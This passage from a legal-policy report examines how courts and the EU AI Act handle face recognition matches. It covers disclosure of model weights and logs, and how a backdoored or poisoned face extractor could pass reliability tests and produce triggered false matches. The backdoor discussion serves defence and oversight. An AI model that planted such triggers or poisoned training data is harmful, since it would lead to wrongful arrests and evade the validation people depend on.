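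ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* records that the appeal court reversed the exclusion on September 25, 2025, and sent the case back. Defence lawyers filed a further brief in April 2026. In their earlier brief, *State v. Tolbert*, Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues had argued that the detective presented a lead as an identification and that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer, often compromises human review. Concealing a search also prevents any test for tampering, because a defendant who does not know about the search cannot ask for its logs.

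### Why reliability tests may never reach the match

Prosecutors dropped the charges against all five people in the table before trial, so no judge had to decide whether the match was reliable enough to put before a jury. Most rules on scientific evidence govern that decision.

In US federal courts, judges decide whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They consider whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has passed peer review, how often it errs and whether the field accepts it. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

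A backdoored extractor could do well on all these factors. Anyone could test it on ordinary photographs, its error rate would be low, and specialists would recognise its design. Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, adds that the version researchers validated may differ from the version that produced the evidence. A defendant could therefore argue that an expert who cannot name the version used has not shown that the method is reliable.

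Federal disclosure rules cover relevant items that the government possesses or controls. These should normally include the search log and the candidate list, but the model's weights and training history usually belong to the vendor. Although Rule 702 does not entitle the defence to a copy of the model, the defence can ask the court to order the vendor to produce the weights and training history. It would need to explain why an examiner needs them.

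A federal rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine output that a party offers without an expert. At present, a prosecutor might try to avoid those requirements by having a police officer present a score to the jury. On the usual timetable for federal rules, the proposal could not take effect before December 2027. Even then, it would apply only to evidence offered in court, and not to a match that police used only to obtain a warrant. It also would not create a right to obtain the model, its version history or its logs.

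### Source code, weights and trade secrets

Courts have more experience with software that interprets mixed DNA samples, and they have disagreed about whether developers must disclose its source code. Afroze contrasts *Commonwealth v. Foley* (Pennsylvania, 2012) and *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (California, 2015), in which judges declined to order disclosure, with *State v. Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021). The court in *Pickett* ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and how they may use it.

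The reasons for keeping a face extractor's weights secret are both commercial and security-related. A rival could use the weights to copy the extractor in minutes. An attacker could use them to design a patch, and the printed patterns described earlier worked far better on the extractor the researchers had designed them for. The court in *Foley* gave another reason for secrecy, that scientists can check whether a program is reliable without reading its code.

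That last reason holds for ordinary errors but fails for a backdoor, which ordinary validation does not reveal. A court can reduce the real risk of leaks without refusing disclosure. An expert could test an archived model at the vendor's office, on a computer that prevents copying, and compare the model's hash with the one recorded on the date of the search. If a vendor refused even this, its claim to be only protecting its business would be weaker.

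An order for source code may also leave out the network's weights, which hold what the network has learned. The code describes only how to run the network. An attacker could carry out every poisoning attack described in this report without changing a line of the program that police run. The defence should therefore ask by name for the weights, the version history and the training records.

New Jersey's appeal court extended disclosure to face recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). New York police had found Francisco Arteaga through a face recognition search for a New Jersey robbery investigation, and witnesses then picked him from photographs. The court held that the defence was entitled to information about the search, including the software, its error rate and the other candidates, because it needed this to challenge the identification.

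*Arteaga* is the most useful of these rulings to someone who suspects tampering, because the court treated the search as relevant even though a witness later identified the suspect. A defendant who relied on it would have a good claim to the search records and the version of the software. It is less certain that a court would extend the ruling to the model's weights. The ruling binds only courts in New Jersey, where lawmakers have since advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

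### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly. Until 2000, the prosecution had to show this before it could rely on a computer record. Parliament then repealed the requirement, so the defence now has to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that there was none.

In the Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software called Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches, and courts convicted hundreds of the people who ran them. The courts presumed that the software worked correctly, and many defendants could not show what was wrong with it because the Post Office and its supplier held the records. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on this presumption in January 2025.

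A backdoor would be even harder to prove than Horizon's faults, because Horizon made errors in many branches, while a backdoored extractor works properly on almost every photograph. The prosecution could point to thousands of successful searches, and the defendant could answer only by testing the model.

Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that could reasonably help the defence or weaken their own case. A search log and a candidate list could qualify if identity is in dispute, but the defence would need a specific reason to demand the supplier's model weights. It would have one if the software matched two people who look nothing alike when they wore the same glasses, but a general worry about backdoors probably would not be enough.

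The presumption matters less when police follow the rule that a search result is intelligence, not evidence. It would matter if an expert relied on the software's score in court, although the expert would still have to defend the method.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming the attacks this report describes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, the Act's term for manipulation of pretrained components.

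The Act classes police searches of recorded footage as high-risk. Afroze, writing in May 2026, expected the duties for high-risk uses to apply from that August, but the EU has since postponed them. The duties will apply to listed uses such as police face searches from December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Several of the duties would create records that an examiner needs. Article 11 requires technical documentation that covers the system's version, the origin of its training data and its security measures. Article 12 requires automatic logs. For face searches, these must record when the search took place, which gallery the system used, which probe led to a match and who checked the result.

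The list has two gaps that matter for backdoors. It does not mention the model's version, so an examiner might have to infer it from the dates. It also requires the probe only for searches that led to a match, so if a backdoor hid the offender and the search returned nobody, the log might not contain the photograph the examiner most needed.

European law requires suppliers and police to keep the logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. Dillon was arrested about eight months after the search that produced his name. Had that rule applied, the log could have been deleted before he knew he needed it.

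The Act also does not give a defendant a copy of any of this. The documentation is for regulators, who must protect trade secrets, and the defence would have to obtain it through national rules on criminal disclosure. Afroze proposes that a missing technical file should count against admitting the evidence and that missing logs should count as a break in the chain of custody. National courts could adopt these proposals, but the Act does not require them to.

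### Matches as leads only

Police forces and vendors answer most of these concerns by saying that a match is only a lead. If detectives use it to find a suspect and then prove the case with fingerprints, phone records or stolen goods, the jury can judge that evidence without knowing how the search worked. Treating matches this way would also protect people against many backdoors, because being able to make two faces match does not let an attacker change other evidence, such as a timesheet.

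Some US courts have accepted a version of this argument. Afroze cites *United States v. Miller* (2021), in which a federal court treated the match as a lead that a detective had confirmed, and so did not apply the *Daubert* test to it. She objects that the detective's opinion depended on the match and was probably influenced by it. The experiments on labelled faces support her objection, but they do not measure how strongly the match influenced that detective.

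A lead can also do serious damage before trial. Lipps spent more than five months in jail, although Biometric Update reports that Clearview requires agencies using its software to acknowledge that its results are not definitive. West Fargo's police held the licence, but a Fargo detective sought the warrant. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) favours regulating face recognition through a special kind of warrant. A warrant application would at least create a dated record of the search, which could later help an examiner find the version of the model that was used.

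How well the leads-only rule works depends on whether the other evidence is independent of the match. Lipps's bank records, Richardson's timesheets and Osorio's work in Nebraska were all independent of it and existed before the arrests. A line-up built around the software's candidate is not independent, and neither is an officer's comparison of two photographs that the software has already paired. Police could reduce the damage from both ordinary errors and triggered matches by looking for an alibi before they ask for a warrant. This would not help with a missed match, because there would be no suspect to check.
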